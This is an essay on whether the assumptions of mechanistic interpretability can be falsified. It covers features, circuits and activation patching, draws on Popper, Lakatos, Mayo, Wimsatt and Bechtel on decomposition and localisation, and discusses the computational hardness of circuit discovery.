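# Can the assumptions of mechanistic interpretability be refuted? Decomposition and localisation as theory and as heuristic

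## How researchers look for features and circuits, and what they assume

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how trained neural networks turn inputs into outputs. Developers design the training procedure, but nobody writes the steps by which the trained network recognises a dog or completes a sentence. Those steps are encoded in millions or billions of learned numbers. Researchers try to recover them by dividing the network into parts (decomposition) and assigning particular operations to particular parts (localisation). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts such work as mechanistic only if it engages with the network's internals and supports claims about cause and effect by intervening on those internals.

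Researchers were doing this kind of work before it was called mechanistic interpretability. In 1986 Hinton and colleagues described how one concept can be represented by many units together. In 2014 Zeiler and Fergus visualised what an image network had learned, and found edge detectors in its early layers and responses to more complex patterns in deeper ones. The current vocabulary of features and circuits dates from 2020 and comes from work on image classifiers. Researchers soon applied it to language models too. With the vocabulary came assumptions about the internal structure of networks. Whether evidence could overturn those assumptions depends on their exact content, which takes some further terminology to state.

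### What is inside a network

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron. It takes numbers from earlier units, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. One common function, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The weights are fixed after training, but the neurons' outputs, called activations, depend on the input. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer form a vector, which is a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of neurons, and a single neuron is the special case where all the other neurons have a weight of zero.

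Language models such as GPT-3 use an architecture called the transformer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it in a form suited to taking it apart. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model converts each token into a vector. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total that the model keeps for each position in the text. Each layer (GPT-3 has 96) takes its input from the stream and adds its result back in. A typical layer contains attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another's, and a block of ordinary neurons (the "MLP"), which works on each position separately. At the end, the model converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large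 ones, while a single head often works in only 64 or 128.

Two facts about this design matter for anyone looking for parts. The output of a set of attention heads is a plain sum,

output = W₁r₁ + W₂r₂ + … + Wₙrₙ,

where rᵢ is what head i has gathered from other positions and Wᵢ is the matrix that writes it into the stream. Each head therefore makes its own separate contribution. The stream itself offers no such ready-made divisions. As Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate it, rotate every matrix that interacts with it to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Its individual coordinates have no special standing, so a researcher who wants meaningful parts there has to find them.

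### Features and circuits

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, define a feature as a scalar function of the input. In practice, this is how strongly one neuron, or one direction, responds. Their best-known example is a family of curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image classifier. These neurons respond to curved boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, each neuron to a different orientation.

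The meaning of "feature" has since shifted. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, note that researchers use the word both for something inside the network, such as a direction, and for a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Borrowing from the philosophy of mind, they call the internal item the vehicle and what it represents the content. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four candidates for the vehicle: single neurons, directions, the elements of a dictionary that a sparse autoencoder learns (an auxiliary model that rebuilds activations from a few active directions), and the nodes of a circuit. The choice matters because a result that counts against neurons as vehicles may not count against directions.

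InceptionV1 contains a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues could not find a subtle property that all three share, and they call neurons like this polysemantic. If one neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single connection between them stands for 25 possible relations, which researchers cannot consider one at a time. Olah and colleagues propose that polysemantic neurons result from superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions.

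A circuit is a subgraph of the network, made up of a set of features and the weights that connect them. One circuit in InceptionV1 detects cars by responding to windows at the top of a patch of the image and wheels at the bottom. Another builds curve detectors from simpler ones in the previous layer. The weights from an early detector to a later one of the same orientation are strongly positive along the shape of the curve, and early detectors for the opposite orientation inhibit the later one.

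### Ablation and patching, with an invented example

Researchers test whether a component matters by interfering with it. Ablation removes the component's contribution, either by setting its activation to zero or by replacing it with its average over many inputs. Activation patching replaces the activation with the value it took on a different input.

Suppose a small language model completes "Monday comes before" with "Tuesday" and "Friday comes before" with "Saturday". (The model and its numbers are fictitious.) A researcher wants to know which component carries the name of the day to the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. She measures the logit of "Tuesday" minus the logit of "Saturday", which is +6 on the Monday prompt and −6 on the Friday prompt. She runs the Monday prompt and saves the output of every attention head. Then she runs the Friday prompt, replaces the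 output of one head, A, with its saved Monday value, and lets the rest of the model compute as usual. The difference rises from −6 to +4, so "Tuesday" now has a higher logit than "Saturday" even though the prompt says "Friday". Doing the same with head B raises the difference only to −5.8. She concludes that head A carries most of the information that distinguishes the two days and head B hardly any.

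Her experiment cannot find the components that handle "comes before", because both prompts contain those words. To find them, she would have to patch between "Monday comes before" and "Monday comes after". More generally, *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) points out that a positive result identifies activations that deal with the difference between the two prompts, and does not support claims about behaviour on other kinds of prompts. Ablation is less selective than patching, because zeroing head A would remove everything it carries, relevant or not.

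The direction of the patch also matters. Copying Monday values into the Friday run tests whether head A is sufficient to bring back "Tuesday", while copying Friday values into the Monday run tests whether it is necessary for keeping that answer. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. If an answer needs two components together, restoring only one does not bring it back, but breaking either one destroys it. If either component is enough on its own, restoring one brings the answer back, and breaking one leaves it intact.

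Real models have that second kind of redundancy, in backup heads that take over when another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite one measurement in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the loss. If head A contributes 5 of the 6 points on the Monday prompt, ablating it would at that rate lower the total by only 1.5 points, and a researcher could easily mistake it for a minor head. The result also depends on the choice of measure. In experiments on models of up to six billion parameters, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that varying the measure and the way of corrupting the prompt could lead to different interpretations. So "the operation is in head A" is always shorthand for a result on certain prompts, with a certain patch and a certain measure.

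### The order of work

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three steps: breaking the network into simpler parts, forming hypotheses about what the parts do and how they interact, and testing those hypotheses. Some researchers instead start from a concept and look for components that correspond to it, often using a probe, a small classifier trained to detect the concept from the network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the concept, but not that the network uses that information.

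The first step, dividing the network into parts, is the least settled. Neurons are the obvious choice, but many are polysemantic, as are attention heads, and Sharkey and colleagues cite work suggesting that some representations spread over several layers. Researchers studying language models have nonetheless commonly used whole heads and MLP layers as the nodes of the graph. They pick a task and a set of prompts, patch nodes and connections one after another to find which ones matter, and work out a description of each of these by trial and error. They usually then check the circuit for faithfulness (how closely it reproduces what the full network does), minimality (whether it contains anything unnecessary) and completeness (whether it leaves out anything that matters).

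Validation can be thorough, as with the curve detectors, for which Olah and colleagues offer seven lines of evidence. Images generated to excite these neurons show curves. The photographs that excite them most contain curves in the expected orientation, and artificial curves also excite them. When the researchers rotate an image, one detector stops responding and the next starts. The incoming weights can be read as a procedure for detecting curves, and later neurons that use the detectors' output respond to shapes such as circles and spirals. Finally, the researchers set the weights by hand to match their explanation, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals. They concede that the neurons might also respond to something else in rare cases. This is strong evidence, but it covers only one family of neurons in an early layer of one model, and most published interpretations have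 not been tested nearly as thoroughly. Sharkey and colleagues complain that researchers have commonly treated hypotheses as conclusions.

When a hypothesis fails its test, Sharkey and colleagues suggest improving either the decomposition or the account of what the parts do. Both responses are sensible, but neither involves giving up the idea that the network has parts with functions. If there is always another decomposition to try, researchers could in principle continue this process forever.

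### Three speculative claims

*Zoom In* stated the programme's assumptions as three claims. The first is that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and correspond to directions. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, and that people can rigorously study and understand both. The third, called universality, is that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks.

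Olah and colleagues call their three claims "deliberately speculative". They cite the precedent of Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Modern biology still accepts two of them, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues see value in stating a strong version of an idea even if it may turn out false. They offer their own three claims both as empirical claims about what networks are like and as normative claims about how it is useful to understand them.

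They rated the three claims differently. They considered circuits "very much falsifiable", since anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when someone edits its weights. For universality they had only anecdotal evidence: curve detectors and a few other low-level features had turned up in several image networks, including AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network. They thought research could continue if universality failed, though it would be confined to a handful of important models, and they offered no similar reassurance about the other two claims.

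### Five assumptions

The three claims combine several assumptions that could be true or false independently. If we separate them and account for research practice since 2020, there are five.

1. *The network has parts that researchers can study in relative isolation.* Elhage and colleagues rewrite a one-layer transformer without MLPs as a sum of paths from input to output, each of which they say one can reason about independently. In deeper models the heads still add their outputs, but later heads work on what earlier ones have written, so the additive form alone does not guarantee isolation.

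2. *A given behaviour depends on few of those parts.* Olah and colleagues often studied circuits of fewer than a dozen features, while allowing that circuits can be much larger. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists a neighbouring assumption, sparsity: each feature or circuit matters on only a small fraction of inputs. The two can come apart. Every part might be idle most of the time, and a single behaviour might still call on thousands of them.

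3. *The parts have functions that people can describe.* The description need not be one that anybody would have guessed. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that did modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) by means of a Fourier transform, which researchers understood only in retrospect. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, allow for features that match no human concept at all.

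4. *Features, in the sense of vehicles, are directions in activation space.* This is the linear representation hypothesis. As Sharkey and colleagues state it, a network represents several concepts together by adding their vectors, and represents the intensity of a concept by the length of its vector. A weak version holds that some concepts work this way and a strong version that all do. One well-established exception would sink the strong version and leave the weak one afloat.

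5. *Similar parts recur across networks.* This is universality again, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) still treats it as an unproven hypothesis. If it held, findings from one model would save a great deal of labour on the next.

Researchers do not always state their assumptions. *Position* (2026), an audit of papers in the field, finds that studies using activation patching also rely on the premises that the chosen components account for every causal pathway, that patching does not activate a parallel circuit that is normally inactive, and that the measure of behaviour reflects the causal property of interest. A well-known 2023 study of how GPT-2 Small picks out the indirect object of a sentence did not state the first premise. Such premises complicate any test of the five assumptions, because a failed experiment may count against a premise rather than an assumption.

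Bereska and Gavves sort the field's central ideas into definitions and hypotheses. They list linear representation, superposition and universality as hypotheses, but they define features as the fundamental units of a network's representations, which cannot be decomposed further into simpler independent factors. In 2020, the statement that features are the fundamental units was a speculative claim. When it serves as a definition, experiments cannot refute it and can only show whether anything in a given network fits it.

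The second assumption can also be read in two ways. Applied to one model and one behaviour, it is a prediction, and a researcher who finds that half the network is involved has refuted it. It can also be read as a heuristic, "look first for a small set of components". A heuristic is a fallible rule for conducting research, judged by its results, so an unsuccessful search is at most a reason to look differently next time. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates the field's causal and mechanistic hypotheses as weakly to moderately falsifiable, and asks for a stable causal unit, predictable effects of intervention and clear criteria for success before calling a claim genuinely falsifiable. It remains to determine which of the five assumptions an experiment could refute and which are instructions about how to look.

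## What it takes to refute a claim, a theory or a research strategy

The philosopher Karl Popper, in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), called a theory falsifiable if it is logically incompatible with at least one possible observation. "All ravens are black" is falsifiable because a single white raven would refute it, though no number of black ones could prove it. A falsifiable theory need not be false or even doubtful, since true theories also rule things out. Popper used falsifiability to mark off the empirical sciences, and accepted the awkward consequence that this excludes claims like "There is a white raven somewhere". No number of black ravens can refute that claim, because the white one may be somewhere else. The assumption that a given behaviour depends on few parts of a network has the same form if we state it as the claim that a small circuit for that behaviour exists.

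### What a failed prediction refutes

Even a falsifiable hypothesis rarely faces a test alone. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that experimenters need auxiliary assumptions, about their instruments and the circumstances, before a hypothesis yields any prediction. If H is the hypothesis, A₁ to Aₙ are the auxiliary assumptions and O is the predicted observation, the reasoning runs:

If H and A₁ and … and Aₙ are all true, then O occurs.
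O does not occur.
Therefore at least one of H, A₁, …, Aₙ is false.

When a prediction fails, logic alone does not identify which of the assumptions behind it is false. Suppose that ablating head A in the invented days-of-the-week model does less damage than the researcher predicted. Head A may matter less than she thought, or a backup head may have taken over, in which case her hypothesis about head A is fine but her assumption that nothing would compensate is wrong. She can test that assumption separately by measuring whether other heads' outputs change when she ablates head A. Duhem's point is a serious obstacle only where researchers cannot or do not run such checks.

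Interpretability research relies on many auxiliary assumptions. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) lists two that researchers make when they search for circuits. They decide in advance what the smallest parts are, and they assume that each part performs exactly one operation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) observe in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder is also committed to the theory that features are linear and rarely active. Some popular designs add the assumption that a feature is not usually both weakly active and important. If an autoencoder finds no feature for some concept, a researcher can therefore blame the network, the linear theory or the autoencoder's design.

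In 1970, Imre Lakatos described science as a competition between research programmes and thought it was a mistake to judge theories one at a time. In his account, each programme has a hard core of assumptions that its members refuse to give up and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions that they change when a test fails. The hard core of Newtonian astronomy was the laws of motion and gravitation. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept those laws and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. In 1846 they found Neptune close to where Urbain Le Verrier had calculated it would be. Le Verrier later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it, and Einstein's theory of gravitation eventually accounted for the anomaly.

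The two rescues were logically alike, so protecting a hard core is not in itself unscientific. Lakatos called a programme progressive if its successive versions predict facts that nobody would otherwise have expected, and at least some of those predictions come true. He called it degenerating if, after each failure, its members only adjust the belt to fit what they already know. A single experiment cannot show which kind a programme is, and Lakatos allowed that a degenerating programme might recover, so applying his criterion to mechanistic interpretability requires a record of several years.

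### What a successful prediction is worth

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo considers the opposite case, where the prediction comes true. In *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996), she argues that such a result supports a hypothesis only if the test was severe. A hypothesis passes a severe test when the data agree with it and the test would very probably have produced data that agreed less well if the hypothesis were false. In the invented model, the result of patching head A is good evidence only because patching head B hardly changed anything; if every head had brought back "Tuesday", the result for head A would have been worthless as evidence.

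The history of saliency maps shows that a field can go for years without severe tests. These maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a network's decision, such as the ears of a cat. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes an experiment in which Adebayo and colleagues (2018) reset all of a network's weights, or trained it on shuffled labels, and drew the maps again. Many of the methods produced nearly identical maps. A simple edge detector, which does not use the network, often produced similar maps too. People find edges salient, so the maps looked right to them whether or not they reflected anything in the network, and agreement with human intuition was therefore not a severe test.

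Psychologists faced a comparable problem in their replication crisis, when questionable research practices had produced large numbers of false positives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites psychology's reforms as a precedent for interpretability. These reforms include pre-registration (recording the hypothesis and the analysis before collecting the data) and statistical corrections for testing many hypotheses at once. Both make tests more severe. If a researcher patches several hundred attention heads and reports the most impressive result, readers need to know how many heads were tested, because one result among that many could look impressive by chance.

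### Heuristics and their characteristic errors

Popper, Duhem and Mayo are mainly concerned with statements, which are true or false. A heuristic is neither, so evidence bears on it differently. The most useful account of heuristics for this purpose is *Reductionism and its heuristics* by Wimsatt (2006), a philosopher of biology who studied the rules scientists follow when they explain a system through its parts. He takes the word "heuristic" from Herbert Simon, who took it from the mathematician George Pólya.

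In Wimsatt's account, a researcher can apply a heuristic correctly to correct information and still get a wrong answer. People use heuristics because they take less time, memory or computation than the alternatives. Each heuristic suits some purposes and not others, and is usually adapted from older ones. Most importantly, its errors are systematic. They occur mainly in certain kinds of case and often in the same direction, so someone who understands how the heuristic works can predict where it will fail and perhaps repair it.

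Wimsatt traces the main bias of reductionist research to the way investigators simplify. An investigator first divides the world into a system and its environment. Both are too complex to study in full, and because she wants to explain the system by its parts, she simplifies the environment first and most severely. Treating the system as uniform and constant would leave her no parts to analyse, but many investigators treat the environment that way without thinking about it. As a result, they underestimate the influence of context. In a circuit study, the system is the set of components under investigation, and the environment includes the rest of the network and all the prompts that the researcher did not try. If Wimsatt is right, such studies will be wrong about this environment more often than about the chosen components. His remedy is to draw the boundary in several places and compare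 the results.

He also lists errors that researchers make when they assign functions to parts. One is to assume that a part's function is to produce whatever the system fails to do without it. By that reasoning, spark plugs are "sputter suppressors", because an engine sputters when somebody removes one. Another is to assume that parts and functions match one to one, an assumption that *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* also finds in circuit discovery. A third is to overlook damage that the experiment itself does. Anyone who ablates attention heads risks making all three errors.

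A heuristic also replaces the original problem with an easier one, and researchers may forget the substitution. The old problem of heredity was to explain both how organisms develop their traits and how they pass them on. Early in the twentieth century, Thomas Hunt Morgan and his colleagues placed genes on chromosomes and successfully explained in great detail how traits pass from parents to offspring, but they did not explain how genes produce traits. A researcher who starts with "how does this model order the days of the week?" and ends with "which heads change this score on these prompts?" has made the same kind of substitution.

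The same episode shows why scientists put up with such faults. When Theodor Boveri and Walter Sutton proposed that hereditary factors are located on chromosomes, they had very little evidence. The historian Lindley Darden later listed ten correspondences between factors and chromosomes, of which biologists could have known only three at the time. The other seven were predictions, and Wimsatt counted another 43 that followed by the early 1920s. Boveri and Sutton had committed themselves far too early by a careful inductivist's standards, but their guess was an excellent guide to what to look for next.

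One failure does not count against a heuristic, because nobody claims that it always works. Wimsatt treats counterexamples as information about a method's limits, which researchers can use to refine it. But he observes that reductionists "inevitably" blame a failed explanation on an incomplete, incorrect or badly bounded description of the system, rather than on reductionism. People who defend a heuristic in this way can keep it after almost any failure. The reasonable case for dropping a heuristic is comparative. Either its results do not justify the effort it takes, or another heuristic does the same job better.

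### Circuit claims, general hypotheses and strategies

Much confusion about whether mechanistic interpretability is falsifiable comes from running together three kinds of thing.

A *circuit claim* is about one network and one behaviour, for example that head A carries the name of the day in a certain model. A *general hypothesis* is about networks as a class, such as that every behaviour has a small circuit or that every feature is a direction. A *strategy* is an instruction, such as "look for a small set of components that accounts for the behaviour".

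Refuting a claim does not necessarily refute the theory behind it, and refuting the theory does not necessarily discredit the research strategy. If the claim about head A is false, some other small set of heads may still handle the days of the week. If no small set does, the hypothesis that *every* behaviour has a small circuit is false, but looking for small circuits may still be the best way to start on the next behaviour. A hundred well-tested circuits would show that the strategy often works, but they would not prove the general hypothesis, because researchers choose behaviours that look tractable.

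Researchers can, however, come close to testing the strategy itself by testing the hypothesis that looking for small circuits succeeds often enough, on networks of this kind, to be worth the effort. Evidence can count against this hypothesis, provided researchers define success and report their failures.

It also matters whether a circuit claim is judged by its truth or by its usefulness. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes mechanistic interpretability as a type of scientific realism, whose goal is to discover the one true algorithm behind a network's behaviour. It contrasts this with the more pragmatic approach of judging explanations by how much they help with a particular task. A pragmatist may not care about the realist's concern that a circuit that predicts well may still be the wrong circuit. On either view, the instruction to look for circuits is neither true nor false.

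### The logic of "every behaviour has a small circuit"

This general hypothesis combines "every" with "there is":

for every behaviour b, there is a circuit C such that C is small and C reproduces b.

One behaviour without a small circuit would refute the claim that for every behaviour there is a small circuit. But to show that a behaviour has no small circuit, a critic must rule out all the candidates, and a researcher who has searched for a year without success has ruled out only the ones she tried. The philosopher John Watkins called statements that combine "every" and "there is" in this way "all-and-some" statements. We can verify any single instance by producing the circuit, but we cannot verify the whole claim, and without further restrictions we cannot refute it either.

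Without a limit on size, the claim is trivial, because the whole network always reproduces its own behaviour. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) observe in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that the entire network counts as a "sufficient circuit", meaning a set of neurons that reproduces the behaviour in isolation. The claim is therefore substantive only because it requires the circuit to be small, and until somebody puts a number on "small", a defender can apply the word to any circuit smaller than the network.

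To make the hypothesis refutable, its proponents must specify in advance a maximum circuit size and an error tolerance, which is how far the circuit's output may depart from the network's. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a maxim that a network can be interpreted only at a given scale of precision, and they add that the choice of precision measure depends on the researcher's purpose. The proponents must also state how they treat everything outside the circuit, since setting it to zero and replacing it with an average can give different scores. Finally, they must list the permissible parts. A network has finitely many circuits if the parts are heads, neurons or the edges between them, but if any direction in activation space can be a part, the candidates form a continuum and no search can exhaust them.

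They must also say what counts as a behaviour. Completing one particular prompt is a behaviour in some sense, and so is writing English. A small circuit may well be responsible for completing the prompt, but it would be very surprising if one were responsible for writing English.

Suppose they settle all this and claim that every behaviour on a certain list has a circuit of at most 50 edges. Each circuit must reproduce the network's output on a certain set of prompts to within 10% when the researcher replaces all other edges with their averages. The claim is now falsifiable in Popper's sense, because a complete check of all the candidates could find none within these limits. But a refutation would apply only to this version. The defender could then propose 60 edges, a tolerance of 15% or a different kind of part, and the original, looser hypothesis would not be refuted. The right question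 is then Lakatos's, whether the new version predicts anything that the old one did not.

Defenders can also weaken the claim from "every behaviour" to "most behaviours". The weaker claim is more plausible, but one counterexample no longer refutes it. Because it is statistical, testing it would require a representative sample of behaviours, which nobody can draw until there is an agreed way of counting them.

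### Too many candidates to check

A claim that can be refuted in principle may still be impossible to test in practice, for example if the test requires checking every possible circuit. Each edge of a graph is either in the circuit or not, so a graph with n edges has 2ⁿ subgraphs. Ten edges give 1,024 subgraphs, which a computer can check almost instantly. A hundred edges give about 1.3 × 10³⁰. At a billion checks per second, checking them all would take about 40 trillion years, and the graphs of language models are far larger.

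A strict size limit helps. The number of subgraphs with at most k edges is

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, k),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i edges out of n. With 100 edges and a limit of 5, this comes to about 79 million candidates, or 22 hours of work at a thousand checks per second. With a limit of 20 it comes to about 7 × 10²⁰, and the same machine would need some 22 billion years. So an exhaustive test is possible for very small circuits in very small graphs. A negative result there would refute the strict hypothesis, although a defender would probably reply that it was never about toy networks.

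Counting candidates does not prove that the problem is hard, because an algorithm might find the answer without checking them all. Adolfi and colleagues investigated whether such algorithms exist. They studied multi-layer perceptrons, which have neurons but no attention heads, and defined a circuit as a subset of the neurons. One of their problems is very close to the test a critic of small circuits would want to run. The algorithm is given a network, one input and a number u, and must either return a circuit of at most u neurons that produces the same output as the network on that input or report that none exists.

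They prove that many versions of this problem are NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows only polynomially with its size, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The problem remains hard even when the network is shallow. Many of their problems also remain hard when an approximate answer is enough, whether that means a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, a circuit within a fixed ratio of the smallest size, or an answer from an algorithm that is only probably right.

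Checking a proposed circuit for a single input is easy, because researchers only have to run it and compare its output with the network's. Ruling out every alternative circuit is hard. If the circuit has to match the network on all possible inputs, even checking it becomes a large task. Adolfi and colleagues think this gap between local problems, which concern one input, and global problems, which concern all of them, helps to explain why some circuits look faithful on the inputs researchers tested but fail on others.

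They also found problems that an algorithm can solve efficiently, such as finding a "quasi-minimal" circuit, which reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one neuron whose removal breaks it. The algorithm removes neurons from the network one by one until the behaviour breaks, then puts the last one back. But the result may still contain any number of superfluous neurons, so it does not show whether a circuit of the required size exists. For example, a search that stops at 200 neurons does not rule out a circuit of 50.

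Ablating neurons one at a time does not provide a shortcut either. Finding a thousand neurons that are each indispensable would not rule out a circuit with fewer than a thousand, because a neuron that is indispensable in the full network may be dispensable in a smaller circuit, for instance if it only cancels out another neuron that the circuit also omits. Adolfi and colleagues therefore distinguish neurons that are necessary in the network's current configuration from neurons that belong to every sufficient circuit. Only the second kind set a minimum size for a circuit. Evidence that half of a network takes part in a behaviour is a strong reason to doubt that a small circuit exists, but it does not prove that there is none.

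These hardness results concern the worst case, and trained networks might be easier. Adolfi and colleagues defend their approach mainly by arguing that little is known about which instances arise in practice. Their proofs give good reason to expect that failed searches will usually remain inconclusive, but they do not show that small circuits are rare or that researchers cannot find them.

### What the field means by "falsifiable"

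When Olah and colleagues called circuits falsifiable in 2020, the test they had in mind was predicting the effect of editing weights. That test applies to claims about particular circuits, but it gives no reason to think that an experiment could refute the general hypothesis that networks consist of such circuits.

Leavitt and Morcos also called for falsifiable work in the same year, but they had less confidence in what researchers were doing. They complained that interpretability papers seldom stated a specific hypothesis and the result that would count against it, and that attractive visualisations gave a feeling of understanding that nobody had verified. One of their cases was the single neuron. Visualising a neuron encourages researchers to assume that the picture is typical of what the neuron does, that the neuron is responsible for a distinct part of the task, and that it is representative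 of the network. Even the first assumption can fail. In their example, a neuron responds to random noise, and a method that generates its "optimal" input may produce a plain grey square, although the images that excite the neuron most look like static.

Leavitt and Morcos cite *Zoom In* among the works that base claims solely on visualisations or qualitative properties. That is too harsh on the curve detector work, because Olah and colleagues also rebuilt the detectors by setting the weights by hand. But the general complaint was fair, and it was again about individual claims. Leavitt and Morcos explicitly wanted to keep intuition as a source of hypotheses, so they left room for heuristics that nobody has to falsify.

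Ayonrinde and Jaburi go further and make falsifiability part of the definition of the field. In their view, mechanistic interpretability produces explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. Model-level explanations concern the network itself, not the prompts, tools and other software around it. Ontic explanations refer to things that really exist in the network, and causal-mechanistic ones trace a chain of causes without gaps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss these three properties at some length but do not explain falsifiability.

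It is easy to state what would count against a claim about a circuit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation faithful to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts, layer by layer, match the network's actual activations. An explanation that predicts these values rules out many observations. It is also easier to refute than one that predicts only the final output, because it can be wrong at every layer.

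The definition does not extend to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's own general hypothesis, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong version is that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence within some "explanatory complexity class". The weak version is that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider at least the weak version necessary for the field's success, but don't argue that it is true. They present it as a conjecture and ask others to make it precise, including what a complexity class is and what "most" means.

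The conjecture has the same logical form as the hypothesis about small circuits: for each important behaviour there is an explanation that people could understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that arguments for it would probably resemble existence proofs, and that finding the explanation might take a lot of computation. Failure to find one therefore does not refute the conjecture. It also needs a size limit for the same reason as before, since a complete record of the network's calculations always exists and always "explains" the output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that the length of an explanation should grow more slowly than the number of parameters. Because this condition concerns a trend, it is compatible with any explanation of a single network, however long. A critic would need a series of networks of increasing size and, for each of them, a proof that no shorter explanation exists.

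Strategies fall outside the definition because an instruction to look for parts does not explain anything. Ayonrinde and Jaburi nevertheless write that a disproof of weak Explanatory Optimism, or a sufficiently convincing argument against it, should lead researchers to consider changing direction. That is sensible advice, but here too it is hard to say what a disproof would look like until someone makes the conjecture precise.

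## Decomposition and localisation as strategies for studying complex systems

Life scientists used decomposition and localisation to study complex systems long before anyone applied them to neural networks, so there is a long record of how these strategies fail and what researchers do next. The standard account is *Discovering Complexity* (Bechtel and Richardson, 1993), which draws its cases from cell biology, genetics and neuroscience. It treats both strategies as heuristics and discusses their failures as well as their successes.

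A complex system can be decomposed structurally, into parts, or functionally, into operations. A cell's parts include its organelles, and its operations include the steps by which it breaks down sugar. Localisation connects the two decompositions by assigning operations to parts. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2024) describes a process in which researchers start from hypothetical parts and refine them as they learn more, until the two decompositions fit together. A neural network's design supplies ready-made parts in the form of layers, heads and neurons, but training determines which operations the network performs, and these may not correspond to those parts.

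### From Broca to systems with feedback

Bechtel (1997), in *Dynamics and Decomposition*, writes that researchers often begin by attributing an entire activity to one part, a step he and Richardson call simple or direct localisation. In 1861 the French surgeon Paul Broca attributed articulate speech to an area in the frontal cortex. His best-known patient could say little except "tan", and after the man's death Broca found damage in that area. Many researchers took Broca to have located language in general.

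In 1874 the German neurologist Carl Wernicke described patients with damage further back in the brain, who spoke fluently but made little sense and had trouble understanding others. He concluded that language involves several tasks and assigned them to different areas. This is complex localisation, in which each of several parts performs one component of the activity and passes its results along in one direction.

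Researchers often then discover that later parts also influence earlier ones. This feedback lets a system regulate its own activity, and Bechtel and Richardson call the result an integrated system. Bechtel's example is the anthropologist Terrence Deacon's hypothesis about language. Electrical stimulation close to the motor cortex disrupts the movements of speech, while stimulation further away begins to disrupt syntax and meaning. Deacon proposed that areas involved in the same activity have two-way connections with each other, settle into a stable state together, and then pass information to areas closer to motor control. In his account, the areas still do different things, but no longer in a simple sequence.

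On the popular reading of Broca, the first localisation of language assigned all of it to one frontal area, which was false. Bechtel thinks simple localisations are worth making even when they are false, because new evidence can often expose what is wrong with them and suggest how to revise them. Wernicke's patients provided such evidence, because damage elsewhere in the brain had impaired their language, which should not have happened if the frontal area handled all of it. They could lose comprehension and remain fluent, which suggested that comprehension and fluency depend on different areas. The vaguer claim that language involves much of the brain would have been consistent with the same evidence, but researchers would have learned nothing from testing it.

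Wernicke's revision was progress by Lakatos's standard, because it also predicted something new. It implied that damage to the connection between the two areas should produce a separate disorder, in which people understand what they hear and speak fluently but choose the wrong words. Neurologists still recognise such a disorder, conduction aphasia, though they disagree about which damage causes it.

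A false localisation is useful only if someone then tests it. *The heuristic of decomposition and localization*, which defends the strategy in brain research, concedes that too many studies have drawn hasty conclusions from thin evidence. Bechtel's defence does not apply to a field that publishes first localisations and moves on to the next behaviour without testing them.

Both strategies also assume that the system is decomposable to a significant degree and hierarchically organised. Bechtel and Richardson think this assumption is sometimes false. Anyone who tries to list a system's parts and operations will produce a list, whether or not the system works that way, so the list is no evidence for the assumption. The relevant evidence is how well the resulting account predicts the system's behaviour.

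Researchers with the same evidence can also make different decisions at what Bechtel and Richardson call choice points. At one, they decide whether the system itself controls the behaviour or merely responds to its surroundings. Another comes after a failure, when they can either revise their account of the parts or redescribe the phenomenon they were trying to explain.

The last part of *Discovering Complexity* covers interconnected networks, the systems that decomposition and localisation fit least well. These include connectionist networks (then the usual term for artificial neural networks). Every unit in such a network does much the same simple thing, and knowing what one unit does reveals little about how the network performs its task. Bechtel and Richardson therefore describe another kind of explanation, which appeals to interactions between simple components without assigning a function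 to each. They still regard such a system as a mechanism, but an "emergent" one.

The book that gave decomposition and localisation their classic description also put neural networks among the systems they suit least. That judgement does not hold for every unit of every network, since InceptionV1's curve detectors are single units with recognisable functions, though polysemantic neurons fit it better.

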